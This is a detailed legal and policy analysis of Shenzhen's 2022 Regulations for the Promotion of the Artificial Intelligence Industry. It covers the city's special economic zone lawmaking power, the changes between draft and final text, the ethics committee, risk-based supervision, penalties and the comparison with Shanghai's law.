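# Shenzhen's 2022 Artificial Intelligence Regulations and the City Legislature That Passed Them

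## Shenzhen's lawmaking power and the drafting of the Regulations, 1992 to August 2022

The Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry (the Regulations) are a local law of Shenzhen, a city of more than 17 million people in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong, next to Hong Kong. The Standing Committee of the city's legislature passed them on 30 August 2022, and they took effect on 1 November. Most of their 73 articles deal with research, data, computing power, funding and customers for the city's AI companies. One of the seven chapters covers governance and provides for a municipal AI ethics committee and supervision based on an application's risk. Shenzhen Daily, in *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022), called the Regulations the first special legislation of their kind in China.

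China had no national law on the AI industry when Shenzhen passed its Regulations in 2022. Shenzhen could legislate first because the national legislature had given it, in 1992, a lawmaking power that most Chinese cities lack.

### The congress, its Standing Committee and the Party

A municipal people's congress is a city's legislature. District congresses elect its deputies for five-year terms, and the full body normally meets once a year. Between sessions, a smaller permanent body, the Standing Committee, acts for the congress and passes most city laws. The congress also elects the mayor, and the city government answers to the congress and carries out its laws.

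The Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress kept its general power to supervise the government but gave itself no particular role in following up the 2022 Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Information Technology writes the AI industry plan, the city government approves it, and the bureau publishes a yearly progress report. The congress's 2014 law on promoting technological innovation, *深圳经济特区科技创新促进条例*, gives the Standing Committee a larger role. Under that law, the city government must submit its science and technology plan to the committee for approval and report regularly on policy and spending, and the committee inspects how well the government applies the technology laws.

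Neither body is independent of the Chinese Communist Party. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), which governs how laws are made, requires every lawmaker to uphold the Party's leadership (Article 3). In practice, the Party's city committee approves the legislative programme and selects the candidates for the top posts in both the congress and the government. Standing Committee votes therefore tend to confirm what Party and government leaders have already decided.

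### Two kinds of city law

Shenzhen can legislate in two ways, and the choice between them affects what a law may contain.

The first is the ordinary municipal regulation, which any Chinese city large enough to have districts can pass. Article 72 of the Legislation Law, in the version in force in 2022, limited these regulations to urban and rural construction and management, environmental protection, and the protection of history and culture. They could not contradict national or provincial law, and the standing committee of the provincial congress had to approve each one before it took effect.

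The other is the special economic zone regulation. Shenzhen became a special economic zone in 1980, one of a handful of places where China's leaders first tried out market reforms and foreign investment. On 1 July 1992, the standing committee of the National People's Congress gave the city its own legislative power as a zone (China Daily, *40 years on development of rule of law in Shenzhen*). The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress (2001) cites that decision in its rules on making regulations. The decision allowed the city's congress and its Standing Committee to enact regulations, and the city government to issue lower-ranking rules.

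The delegation requires the city to follow the Constitution and the "basic principles" of national laws and of administrative regulations, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issues. This is looser than a duty to follow every provision. Article 74 of the Legislation Law confirms the power. Under Article 90, if a zone regulation varies a national law, an administrative regulation or a provincial regulation within the terms of the delegation, the zone's version applies inside the zone. The city must explain any such variation when it files the regulation with higher authorities. The zone has covered all of Shenzhen since 2010, so its regulations now apply across the whole city. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) keeps both powers under new numbers, with ordinary regulations in Article 81 and zone regulations in Articles 84 and 101.

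The second route suited a law on AI better because promoting an industry fits badly under construction, the environment or heritage, and a zone regulation needs no provincial approval. The heading of the city's 2001 rules on making regulations records approval from Guangdong, dated 31 May of that year. But the heading of the AI law, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), records only the vote of the city's Standing Committee, and the Chinese legal database PKULaw classifies the text as a special economic zone regulation.

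The wording of Article 1 is another sign that Shenzhen was using the lawmaking power delegated to it in 1992. In Chinese, the article bases the Regulations on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of the relevant laws and administrative regulations, which is the formula of the 1992 delegation. The best-known English version, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), omits the principles. It has "in accordance with relevant laws and administrative regulations", which makes the law read like an ordinary one that applies national rules. *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), the English text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, keeps the phrase. AGORA's entry, however, lists the date of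 publication, 5 September 2022, as the date of proposal, and the date of entry into force, 1 November, as the date of enactment. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), the AI law that Shanghai passed three weeks after Shenzhen's, correctly leaves the phrase out of its Article 1, because Shanghai legislated under its ordinary powers.

Judging by the text, the drafters made little use of this freedom. No article names a national rule and then departs from it. The closest is Article 44, which permits pilot trials of certain low-risk AI products before a national or local standard exists, but this fills a gap rather than overriding a standard. On penalties, Article 72 refers to the Civil Code and other national laws. Here, the zone power mainly allowed the city to legislate on AI at all, and to do so without waiting for the province.

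### The 2020 reform plan and the reasons for a law

By 2022 the Standing Committee had used the zone power to legislate on technology several times. The innovation law described above dates from 2008, and its first article contains the same "basic principles" formula. A data law followed in July 2021. Hogan Lovells' *Shenzhen finalizes the local data regulation* (2021) described it as an important elaboration of policy at a time when national data law was changing fast. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' regulations on smart and connected vehicles (2022) were issued on 23 June 2022 and took effect on 1 August. They were the country's first full set of rules on such vehicles, according to Yicai Global's *Shenzhen Lays Out China's First Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, and cleared legal obstacles to selling and using driverless cars. The Standing Committee passed the Shenzhen Municipal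 People's Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Digital Economy Industry* (2022) on the same day as the AI law, and Article 1 again contains the formula.

These laws had political backing from Beijing. In October 2020 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued a reform plan for Shenzhen covering 2020 to 2025. Its full title calls the city a "demonstration area of socialism with Chinese characteristics", a status the central leadership had given Shenzhen in August 2019. The plan encouraged the city to explore legislation in emerging fields, including AI. *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub with special guideline*, in the South China Morning Post, describes this as freedom to explore laws for emerging industries. *China the road to becoming an AI superpower will be mainly paved by Shenzhen* (Tech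 Wire Asia, 2022) treats the AI law as a result of the plan.

City departments cited the plan when they argued for new laws. The clearest example is the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *关于《深圳经济特区外商投资条例（征求意见稿）》的说明*, an explanatory note on a draft foreign investment law. It begins the case for legislating with a speech by Xi Jinping, then cites the reform plan and a first list of powers that accompanied it. The note also shows how one Shenzhen bill began. The commerce bureau did the research, asked for comments and wrote the text, following a legislative schedule that the congress and the city government had set.

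In June 2021 the congress said the AI law would promote the local industry and serve as "a pilot project in the exploration of AI legislation" for the country, as quoted in Deng's *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development*. In September 2022, after the law was adopted, the city focused more on risk. It said that AI was growing quickly and raising new problems of security, privacy and fairness, and that the country had no specific legislation for the industry. Shenzhen therefore needed, it said, to regulate its AI industry "in an orderly manner" and explore a Chinese approach to AI governance. In both statements, officials presented the city as a testing ground for national policy, a role special economic zones have had since the beginning.

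The commercial motive was no secret either. The South China Morning Post reported that Shenzhen had over 1,300 AI-related firms, according to the local industry association. It also cited an estimate by the consultancy iiMedia Research that the national industry was worth 150 billion yuan (about US$21.5 billion) and would pass 400 billion by 2025. Two months later, Shenzhen Daily reported that China's core AI industry had already passed 400 billion. The two figures for the industry's size can't both describe the same thing, and neither is much use without a definition of what it counts.

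### From submission to publication

The city had put the AI law on its list of 222 key tasks for 2021, according to China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), and treated it as a priority bill alongside one on the cell and gene industry. Policymakers submitted the draft on 28 June 2021. The congress announced the submission the next day and summarized the contents, as reported in *Shenzhen* (2021), a notice from the legal news service DataGuidance. According to the summary, the draft would shorten the approval chain for AI products, allow pilot trials of low-risk ones and create an ethics committee. The summary also described balancing innovation against a "bottom line".

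The Standing Committee published the draft for comment on 14 July 2021, and the public had until 30 July to send in views by email. The committee adopted the final version thirteen months later, at its eleventh meeting, on 30 August 2022.

Sources give several dates for the law's publication. The Standing Committee dated its official notice, No. 64, 5 September. DataGuidance later updated *Shenzhen* (2021), its notice on the public consultation, to say that the congress announced the law on 8 September. According to CSET's translators, the text went up on the congress website on 9 September. The city gazette, hosted by Shenzhen Government Online (2022), published it on 30 September. The law took effect on 1 November, the city's Entrepreneurs' Day, together with the digital economy and foreign investment laws.

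### What changed between draft and law

Tech Wire Asia reported that the final text was "far shorter" than the draft but gave no reason for the cuts. Much of the draft's structure survived, including the ethics committee, supervision according to risk, pilot trials for low-risk products and a duty on companies to train their staff in AI ethics. Article 10 kept the rule that officials should supervise the industry in an "inclusive and prudent" way. The differences below come from comparing the adopted Chinese text with descriptions of the draft from 2021. Some of those descriptions, including Deng's and China Briefing's, predate the draft's publication, so they are better evidence of the draft's contents than of its wording.

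The change that drew the most notice was the removal of a provision encouraging hospitals to set up simpler reviews so that AI products could reach testing faster. The South China Morning Post reported that the final law "simply encourages" medical institutions to use AI for tasks such as image processing and decision support. This slightly overstates the change, because Article 46 still encourages hospitals to recognise one another's ethics reviews of clinical trials for registered medical devices, with the stated aim of making trials of AI devices more efficient. The article also permits the use of inspection reports from third-party bodies that national regulators have approved.

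The draft, as Deng described it, would also have made government departments and state-owned companies early users of AI and had them give it priority in procurement. Under Article 38 of the final law, state bodies and public enterprises still "shall take the lead" in using AI products, in CSET's translation. But the law has no procurement preference, which would probably have been worth more to a start-up looking for its first large customer.

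*Artificial intelligence in a digital age in China*, a briefing for company lawyers by Lin, Xing and colleagues, identifies two further proposals that were left out of the adopted law. One was a trial of free data flows for AI across the Greater Bay Area, which consists of Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in Guangdong, including Shenzhen. The other would have had the ethics committee "detect and decide on cases" with serious social effects, such as data monopolies, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and data poisoning (deliberately corrupting the data an AI system learns from). Under the adopted law, the committee writes norms, studies effects and monitors companies, but its listed duties do not include deciding cases.

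The definition of AI also got shorter. The draft definition, as translated in *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (China Justice Observer, 2021), covered theories, methods, technologies and applications, and mentioned learning from external data. Article 2 of the final law defines AI as the simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence by computers, or by equipment they control, through means such as perceiving the environment, acquiring knowledge and deduction. It no longer lists learning from data separately, although "acquiring knowledge" is broad enough to include it.

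For AI safety, the most striking difference is in the risks that developers and users of AI must assess. DataGuidance's summary of the draft lists five. The first is that an AI system's behaviour and influence exceed "the predetermined, understood, and controllable range" and so harm society. That is, the system does things that its makers did not intend, do not understand or cannot stop. The other four are misuse and abuse, infringement of basic rights such as privacy and property, unfair judgments about particular groups, and damage to social trust.

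The adopted Article 72 has no such list. It requires an ethics review and a risk assessment of possible harm to national interests, public safety, commercial order and individual rights, and it prohibits conduct such as discrimination and exploitative pricing. Several of the draft's concerns reappear there in another form, but the first, whether the makers understand and can control what they have built, does not. An assessor could still consider it indirectly, since a system beyond its makers' control might well endanger public safety. The closest wording left in the law is "secure and controllable" (安全可控), which Articles 4 and 63 include among the general principles for the industry.

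## The ethics committee and risk-based supervision in the adopted text

Chapter 6 covers governance and contains ten of the law's 73 articles, Articles 63 to 72. Four of the other six chapters promote the industry. Three articles outside Chapter 6 also bear on governance. Article 2 defines AI, Article 10 sets the general approach to supervision, and Article 44 permits pilot trials.

The promotional chapters (Articles 13 to 62) offer companies four main kinds of help. The city must open public data through a shared platform, with a catalogue for AI developers. It encourages universities and companies to share computing power, using facilities such as the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. State bodies take the lead in using AI, and the city regularly publishes a list of tasks for which it wants AI products. Funding comes from the research budget, the city's investment funds and credit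 guarantees for start-ups. The city may also subsidise companies that use AI to upgrade their equipment. CSET translates this provision as "shall provide financial support", but the Chinese verb is 可以, which AGORA correctly translates as "may".

### What counts as AI

Article 2 defines AI in terms of using computers to simulate or extend human intelligence. The congress published an explanation of the law, which CSET translated along with the articles. According to the explanation, no Chinese law had yet defined AI, so the drafters started from the State Council's 2017 AI development plan and also drew on national ethics guidelines and a Guangdong industry plan.

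Schildkraut and Zhang (2023), in *What To Know About China's New AI Regulations*, found Shenzhen's definition generally in line with the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's definition covers machine-based systems that influence their environment by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Shenzhen's depends on whether a system imitates or extends human intelligence rather than on what it produces, which is harder to apply and probably covers quite simple software. It has no threshold for computing power, number of users or ability to learn. A broad definition does little harm in a law that hands out support, but the same definition also determines who has to assess risks and disclose products.

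### The duties of the ethics committee

Article 65 requires the city government to set up a municipal AI ethics committee, following "relevant national regulations on AI governance" that it does not name. The congress's explanation makes clear that this committee and the special AI governance agency are the same body. Some early summaries, such as DataGuidance (2022), listed them separately, which could give the impression of two new bodies.

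The committee's first duty is to study and write ethical and safety norms for AI. (The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and the English versions vary.) Because Article 72 requires everyone engaged in AI research or application to follow "AI ethical and security norms", the committee could add to companies' obligations without a new vote of the Standing Committee. The Regulations do not specify whose norms count under Article 72. National norms presumably count too, since otherwise companies would have had nothing to follow on the day the law took effect.

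It must also build a system for managing the norms and guide how they are written and put into practice. This seems to concern norms written by other bodies, such as the industry associations that Article 68 encourages to draft guidelines.

The committee's third duty is to analyse how data and algorithms affect information rights, social ethics and employment. Article 67 gives related work to other departments. The science and technology department runs "AI social experiments" on incomes, behaviour and the structure of employment, while the Bureau of Industry and Information Technology (the industry bureau) studies AI's overall effect on the economy and society. No article requires these bodies to share their findings with one another.

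The committee's next duty is to issue practical guides, white papers and collections of good examples to help different types of company set up their own ethics systems. This is the easiest of its duties to carry out because it requires no power over anyone.

Finally, the committee assesses and supervises how AI companies in Shenzhen follow the norms. This is its only duty that involves scrutinizing individual companies, but Article 65 of the Shenzhen law gives it no express power to investigate them, or even to ask for a document. By contrast, Article 63 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets officials question the people concerned, copy contracts and records, and carry out on-site inspections. Article 65's list of duties ends with a catch-all item for other appropriate activities, but that would be a weak basis for compulsory inspections.

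### What Article 65 leaves out

The article has no rules on who sits on the committee, who appoints its members or how long they serve. It does not require the committee to be independent of the government or AI companies. It provides no budget, no deadline for setting the committee up and no duty to publish assessments. The committee cannot fine a company or stop a product.

The city could fill some of these gaps in the document that creates the committee, but other Chinese rules do address membership. The Personal Information Protection Law makes very large internet platforms set up an independent body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise their handling of personal data. A 2025 article in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News describes national measures under which ethics committees inside universities and companies include experts in technology, its applications, ethics and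 law. Those committees sit within the organisations they advise, so they are not a direct model for a municipal one. Shenzhen's drafters could still have included a similar sentence on membership, but they did not.

The regulations give the daily work to the industry bureau, which is an awkward choice. Article 6 makes the bureau responsible for implementing, coordinating and "supervising" the industry's development, in CSET's translation, though the Chinese verb 督促 is closer to "urging on". The bureau drafts the industry plan, can subsidise companies, recruits AI suppliers for the city's list of tasks and publicises the industry's achievements. Under Article 61 it also helps to guide public opinion about AI. Yet Article 70 encourages the public to report to it any companies that break the law or the ethical norms.

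Whoever runs a committee's daily work usually prepares its papers and helps decide which cases it hears. An official who has spent a year attracting a company to Shenzhen has little reason to make reviewing that company a priority. The law also does not require outside members or published findings, either of which would make such a bias easier to spot.

There are still arguments for the arrangement. The bureau knows the companies and their products, and a new committee with no staff of its own has to borrow some. Companies may speak more openly to a department that also helps them. Article 65 gives the bureau only the daily work, so the committee's members could still make its decisions. Other departments, including those for market supervision and cyberspace, keep their own responsibilities under Article 6. The national government has since done something similar. According to CADE's *China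 introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development*, the industry ministry issued the country's AI ethics review measures together with nine other departments.

These arguments are strong for guides and white papers, where the committee needs the companies' cooperation. They are much weaker for assessing individual companies, where the conflict of interest is real and the text has no safeguard against it.

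### Supervision by risk

Article 10 calls for "inclusive and prudent" supervision and requires city departments to write rules suited to new technologies and business models. It also introduces graded and categorized supervision (分级分类监管), under which the strictness of oversight depends on the application.

Article 66 sets out the scheme for risk-based supervision. Officials are to consider an application's risk level, the setting in which it is used and how far its effects reach. High-risk applications are subject to advance assessment and risk warnings, while medium- and low-risk ones require advance disclosure and later tracking.

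The three risk levels therefore lead to only two kinds of supervision under Article 66. High-risk applications need an assessment, while medium- and low-risk applications need only a disclosure. The distinction between medium and low risk still matters under Article 44, which allows pilot trials only for low-risk products.

The Regulations define none of the three levels and give no examples. Article 66 leaves the details to implementing measures that the city government must write, and sets no deadline for them. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that the government planned to define the levels. Seven months later, Schildkraut and Zhang wrote that it was not yet clear which products would count as high-risk.

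The article leaves the procedure just as open. For high-risk applications, it does not specify whether the developer, the company using the product, a testing firm or the government carries out the assessment, or who issues and receives the risk warning. For the other applications, "disclosure" might mean a public notice or a form sent to an office, and "tracking" might mean anything from a yearly questionnaire to continuous monitoring.

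Schildkraut and Zhang thought high-risk products would probably have to pass a compliance review before going on the market. That is a reasonable guess about how the scheme would develop, but the Shenzhen text does not go that far. Article 66 mentions an assessment but no approval, and it sets no consequence for a bad result. On the wording alone, a company could assess a product, find serious risks, issue a warning and still sell it, provided no other law prohibited the sale.

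### The pilot trial

City publicity gave more prominence to Article 44 than to the risk levels. Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) put it in the headline. The article allows companies to try out a product or service through tests, experiments and pilot projects if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is low-risk.
- No national or local standard for it exists yet.
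- It meets an advanced international product standard or specification.
- It falls outside areas involving national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety.

China Briefing's *AI in China* expected this kind of risk-based management to help innovation, but the conditions make that doubtful. A product too new to have a Chinese standard may well have no international one either, and would then fail the third condition. The exclusions are also broad. A missing standard is most likely to hold up a product in fields such as medicine and transport, where regulators check products before people use them, but many of those products are excluded because they affect personal safety. The "public interest" exclusion could cover many more products, depending on who interprets it.

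Article 44 does not specify whether a company needs permission for each trial, which office would grant it, how long a trial can last or who pays if something goes wrong. It does not waive any other law. Because the first condition depends on a risk level that the Regulations do not define, a cautious company would probably ask the industry bureau before relying on the article.

### What companies must do and may not do

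Articles 69 to 72 describe the groups that bear their duties in three different ways. Article 69 applies to "AI enterprises", which must write ethical and safety norms into their professional codes and cover ethical risks and the law in staff training. It also encourages them to use technical methods to prevent such risks. Article 71 applies to those who provide AI products and services. Article 72 applies more widely, to any organisation or individual engaged in AI research and application, which seems to include a company that only uses someone else's product.

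Under Article 71, providers must explain their algorithms in a way the public can easily understand. The duty covers public decision-making and commercial fields that involve the public interest. The article gives no examples of either. It appears to require a general account of how an algorithm works, and it does not give people a right to learn why an algorithm made a particular decision about them.

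The Regulations set no format for the ethics review and risk assessment that Article 72 requires. They do not require companies to file, publish or keep the results, or to complete the assessment before releasing the product. The Personal Information Protection Law is much more specific about its own assessments. Companies must complete them in advance, cover a set list of topics and keep the reports for at least three years.

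The article then prohibits seven kinds of conduct:

- providing products or services that endanger national security or the public interest
- violating privacy or rights over personal information
- providing products or services that endanger physical or mental health
- discriminating against users because of race, sex, nationality, ethnicity, religion and so on
- using algorithms for price discrimination, consumer fraud or similar practices, based on users' habits, preferences or ability to pay
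- using deep synthesis, the Chinese regulators' term for AI that generates or alters media, for prohibited purposes
- any other conduct that breaks the law or the ethical and safety norms

In the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' Chinese text, the discrimination ban's list of grounds includes the character 等 ("and so on"), so the ban can also cover grounds such as age or disability. CSET and AGORA both leave the character out, which makes the list look closed.

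A smaller translation problem affects Article 33, on data. Unless other rules provide otherwise, a company must de-identify (去标识化) lawfully obtained personal data when passing it on. CSET translates the term as "anonymize", while AGORA's version applies it to the companies, which "shall be anonymous". The difference matters because anonymized data no longer counts as personal under the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), but de-identified data is still covered.

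### Penalties from other laws

The Regulations contain no fines of their own and name no authority to enforce Article 72. Its last paragraph refers violations to the Civil Code and to laws on national security, personal information, consumer rights and related matters. The Civil Code mostly lets injured people claim compensation, so a regulator can punish a violation only if it also breaches one of the other laws.

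The wording further narrows the penalty sentence, which covers only violations of "the preceding paragraph" (前款), meaning the list of prohibitions. The duty to carry out a risk assessment is in the paragraph before that list, so the penalty sentence does not directly cover skipping the assessment. A regulator could argue that the last prohibition, on other unlawful or unethical conduct, covers it. Even then, the regulator would have to find a penalty in another law. The duties to train staff and explain algorithms have the same problem.

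Where national law already prohibits the conduct, the penalties can be substantial. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 1 million yuan, and the person directly in charge up to 100,000 yuan, according to Prighter's English text of the penalties, *Chapter VII (Art. 66 - 71)*.

Shenzhen's legislators could have written penalties of their own, as they had done a year earlier in the city's data regulations. Those regulations prohibit companies from using data analysis to treat equivalent customers differently, with exceptions such as promotions for new users. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases the fine can reach 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, up to 50 million yuan. Since Article 72 of the AI law also refers to other "relevant" regulations,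 a company that used AI to overcharge loyal customers could probably face these fines, though the AI law itself would add little to the case against it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that local AI rules typically repeat existing provisions and promote regional industry without creating new legal norms. This is largely accurate for Shenzhen's list of prohibitions, but less so for the ethics committee, the risk levels and the duty to explain algorithms, which go beyond the laws that Article 72 cites. Unlike the prohibitions, however, these newer provisions carry no penalties.

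### Example: a hiring screener

Suppose a Shenzhen company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and a local employer uses it to choose whom to interview. The software extracts information from text and draws conclusions, so it meets the definition of artificial intelligence in Article 2. The seller is an AI company and must cover ethics in its professional code and staff training. The employer is probably not an AI company, although the Regulations do not define that term.

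The law does not settle the software's risk level. The software affects people's livelihoods and might rank thousands of them, which points towards high risk. If the city classed it as high-risk, someone would have to assess it in advance, whereas a medium-risk classification would require only disclosure and later tracking. A pilot trial is unlikely because only low-risk software qualifies.

Both companies seem to fall under the risk assessment duty in Article 72, but the text does not specify whether the employer can rely on the seller's assessment or must do its own. It is also unclear whether Article 71 requires an explanation of the algorithm. Hiring by a city department might count as public decision-making. A private employer would have to be in a commercial field "involving the public interest", which the law has no test for.

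If the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, Article 72 does not clearly protect those women. It prohibits discrimination against "users" (用户), and the user of this software is arguably the employer. A court or regulator could read the word broadly enough to include applicants, especially if they upload their details to the system themselves, or could rely on the ban on other unlawful conduct.

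National privacy law gives the applicant more protection than the Shenzhen law. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair. When such a decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, that person can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Article 55 requires the company to assess the effect on personal information before it starts making automated decisions. A well-advised applicant would rely on these provisions first and might not need to cite the Shenzhen law.

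### Example: a stock-checking tool

A shop might use a camera and software to count the goods on its shelves and alert the owner when it is time to reorder. Article 2 covers this system too, because the camera perceives its environment and the software works out what is missing. Almost anyone would call the system low-risk, provided the camera does not record customers.

Article 66 requires disclosure in advance and tracking afterwards even for low-risk applications, with no exception for small businesses or trivial uses. Read literally, the article requires somebody to disclose the shelf camera before the shop switches it on. The text does not specify whether the shop or the manufacturer must do so, or who should receive the disclosure. Article 72 also calls for an assessment of possible harm, which for this tool might take one page. Article 71 almost certainly does not apply, because counting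 tins involves no public interest.

The tool is a good candidate for a pilot trial because it has no bearing on national security or personal safety. To qualify, it would still need to meet an advanced international standard, and there must be no Chinese standard for it. But the manufacturer may have little use for a trial, since the Regulations do not prohibit the sale of products that lack a standard.

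If the manufacturer updates the software so that the camera recognises regular customers and the shop charges them more, the tool now handles personal information and falls under the ban on exploitative pricing. Its risk level ought to rise, but the Regulations have no rule on when a company must reassess a product it has already disclosed.

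## First reactions and the comparison with Shanghai, autumn 2022

Most early commentary on the Regulations was descriptive. City media promoted them and news outlets summarised them. The few lawyers and researchers who looked closely usually discussed them alongside a similar law Shanghai passed on 22 September 2022. Published criticism of particular articles of the Regulations is scarce, and very little of it comes from named Chinese legal scholars.

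### Two claims to be first

Shenzhen's official message focused on the pilot trials and on the law being the first of its kind in China. Shenzhen Daily, the city's English-language newspaper, opened its September article with the trials and called the law China's first special legislation on the AI industry. The congress used almost the same phrase in its published explanation. When the law took effect, Shenzhen Daily repeated both points. Its two articles mention the ethics committee, but neither covers risk-based supervision under Article 66 or explains that the city still had to write the detailed rules for it.

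The claim is correct if it means the first Chinese law specifically on the AI industry, but wrong if it means the first AI rules of any kind. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had already issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 (Sheehan 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*).

Asia News Network's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI* (2022), a China Daily article, made a similar claim for Shanghai's law, calling it the first such effort "at the provincial or municipality level". Shanghai is one of four Chinese cities that rank as provinces, and Shenzhen is not, so the claim is true if "municipality" means one of those four. Shanghai's law also took effect on 1 October, nine days after it passed and a month before Shenzhen's took effect.

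### News coverage

The South China Morning Post was less celebratory than the city's own media. It pointed out that many of China's main AI companies were struggling to make a profit and that US restrictions limited access to advanced chips. A city law can't do much about either problem. Shenzhen's offers shared computing power and credit guarantees, and Article 45 adds a trading platform for electronic components and integrated circuits, but these measures can't replace chips that foreign suppliers aren't allowed to sell. Shanghai's law deals with chips more directly in Article 40, which supports chip design and directs two city departments to promote AI chips built on self-developed technology in major computing projects.

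Kaur (2022), writing in the trade publication Tech Wire Asia, covered mostly the same points but wrongly reported that low-risk products "will be made to undergo testing and trials". Article 44 permits such pilot trials but does not require them.

The boldest prediction came in 2021, before the law existed, when China Briefing, published by a consultancy for foreign investors, suggested that Shenzhen's rules might influence national standards because the city was a leader in AI and home to companies such as Tencent and Huawei. That gives national regulators a reason to pay attention to Shenzhen, but not much reason to copy its law. *AI Policy in China*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a better reason, which is that China has long tried policies locally and adopted them nationally if they seem to work. However, it makes this point about later local policies on large AI models,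 not about the 2022 Regulations.

Coverage of Shanghai's law was also favourable, but it quoted more people. Yan Rui, legal affairs director of the Shanghai congress's Standing Committee, told reporters that the law emphasised innovation and guidance for future development. Shi Zhiru, vice-president of the technology company Dgene, praised its attention to standards for algorithms, data security and privacy. The China Daily article put the 2021 output of Shanghai's larger AI companies at 305.68 billion yuan. That is about twice iiMedia's estimate for the whole country, another sign that such figures depend heavily on what is counted.

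### Lawyers and researchers

Schildkraut and Zhang wrote the most detailed legal commentary in English. They treated the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws as a pair of frameworks whose details the city governments would add later, probably drawing on non-binding national guidance such as the 2021 *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. They offered little criticism of the laws. They warned companies to check their products against the new rules, and remarked that the Western press had paid less attention to China's AI regulation than to Europe's.

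Wang and four colleagues, including law academics in Guangzhou and Shanghai, complain that local AI rules mostly repeat existing law. This is the nearest thing to a critique by Chinese legal scholars, but they name only Shanghai as an example and make the point in two sentences, without going through the articles of either city's regulations.

Other researchers left out the city laws or mentioned them briefly. Sheehan's study, one of the fullest accounts in English of how China makes AI rules, deliberately excludes local regulations. That was reasonable for a study of binding controls, because the national rules require developers to register certain algorithms and assess their security, while Shenzhen's law has no comparable filing system. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) gives the two cities a single row in a table and attributes both laws to the municipal governments, although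 the legislatures passed them. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) contrasts China with the European Union by stating that Chinese regulations do not use the term "high-risk" (高风险), but both city laws use it.

*AI Ethics and Governance in China* describes a project comparing the Shanghai and Shenzhen laws with European approaches. The project uses official documents, Chinese media coverage and commentary by local experts, with interviews to follow.

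Both laws are mainly promotional and have a chapter on governance, but CSET's introductions to its translations could also mislead English-language readers about how the cities differ. For Shenzhen, CSET stresses ethical guidelines against discrimination and invasions of privacy. For Shanghai, in its introduction to *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), it stresses computing, finance, talent and the use of AI in running the city.

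### The two laws compared

Shanghai's law has 72 articles, of which Articles 64 to 70 cover governance. The table compares the main points with Shenzhen's.

| Point | Shenzhen | Shanghai | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Special economic zone power | Ordinary power of a province-level city | Legal, but with little practical effect |
| Definition of AI | Computers simulating or extending human intelligence | Similar, with a separate list of technologies | Mostly wording |
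| Ethics body | Writes norms and supervises companies | Writes guidelines and advises | Legal |
| High-risk products | Advance assessment and risk warning | Official list and compliance review | Legal, once detailed rules exist |
| Medium- and low-risk products | Advance disclosure, later tracking | Advance disclosure, later control | Mostly wording |
| Room for trial and error | Pilot trials for some low-risk products | Trials for medium- and low-risk products, a possible sandbox and a no-penalty list | Legal |
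| Penalties | Refers to other laws | No penalty clause | Mostly wording |

### Powers and definitions

Shanghai could legislate on AI without a special zone power because the Legislation Law's limits on the subjects of city laws did not apply to cities that rank as provinces. Shenzhen had more freedom to vary national rules but hardly used it, so a company would be unlikely to notice this difference in legislative power.

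The two cities' definitions of AI are closely related. Shanghai's Article 2 covers "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that simulate human intelligence and use knowledge to get the best results. Schildkraut and Zhang show that this definition follows a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards almost word for word.

Article 71 of the Shanghai law defines "AI technologies" as those in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, including machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. A company selling very simple automation software could use that list to argue that Shanghai's law does not apply to it, but it would have a weaker argument under Shenzhen's definition. For nearly any product that people would normally call AI, the result would be the same in both cities.

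### The ethics bodies

Shanghai's Article 66 sets up an expert committee on AI ethics. The committee organises the writing of ethics guidelines, advises government departments, encourages companies to set up their own ethics systems and educates the public. It also assesses the risks of AI in important areas such as health and public safety. Shenzhen's committee must also assess and supervise individual companies, though the law gives it few means of doing so.

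Companies' duties to follow ethical norms also differ, although this isn't clear from the English text. Article 67 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) requires those who develop or use AI to "observe ethical standards", but the Chinese text requires them only to strengthen their ethical awareness (增强伦理意识). Shenzhen's Article 72 requires them to comply with ethical and security norms (应当遵守人工智能伦理安全规范). A norm from Shenzhen's committee could therefore legally bind companies, while a guideline from Shanghai's would be advisory unless another rule made it compulsory.

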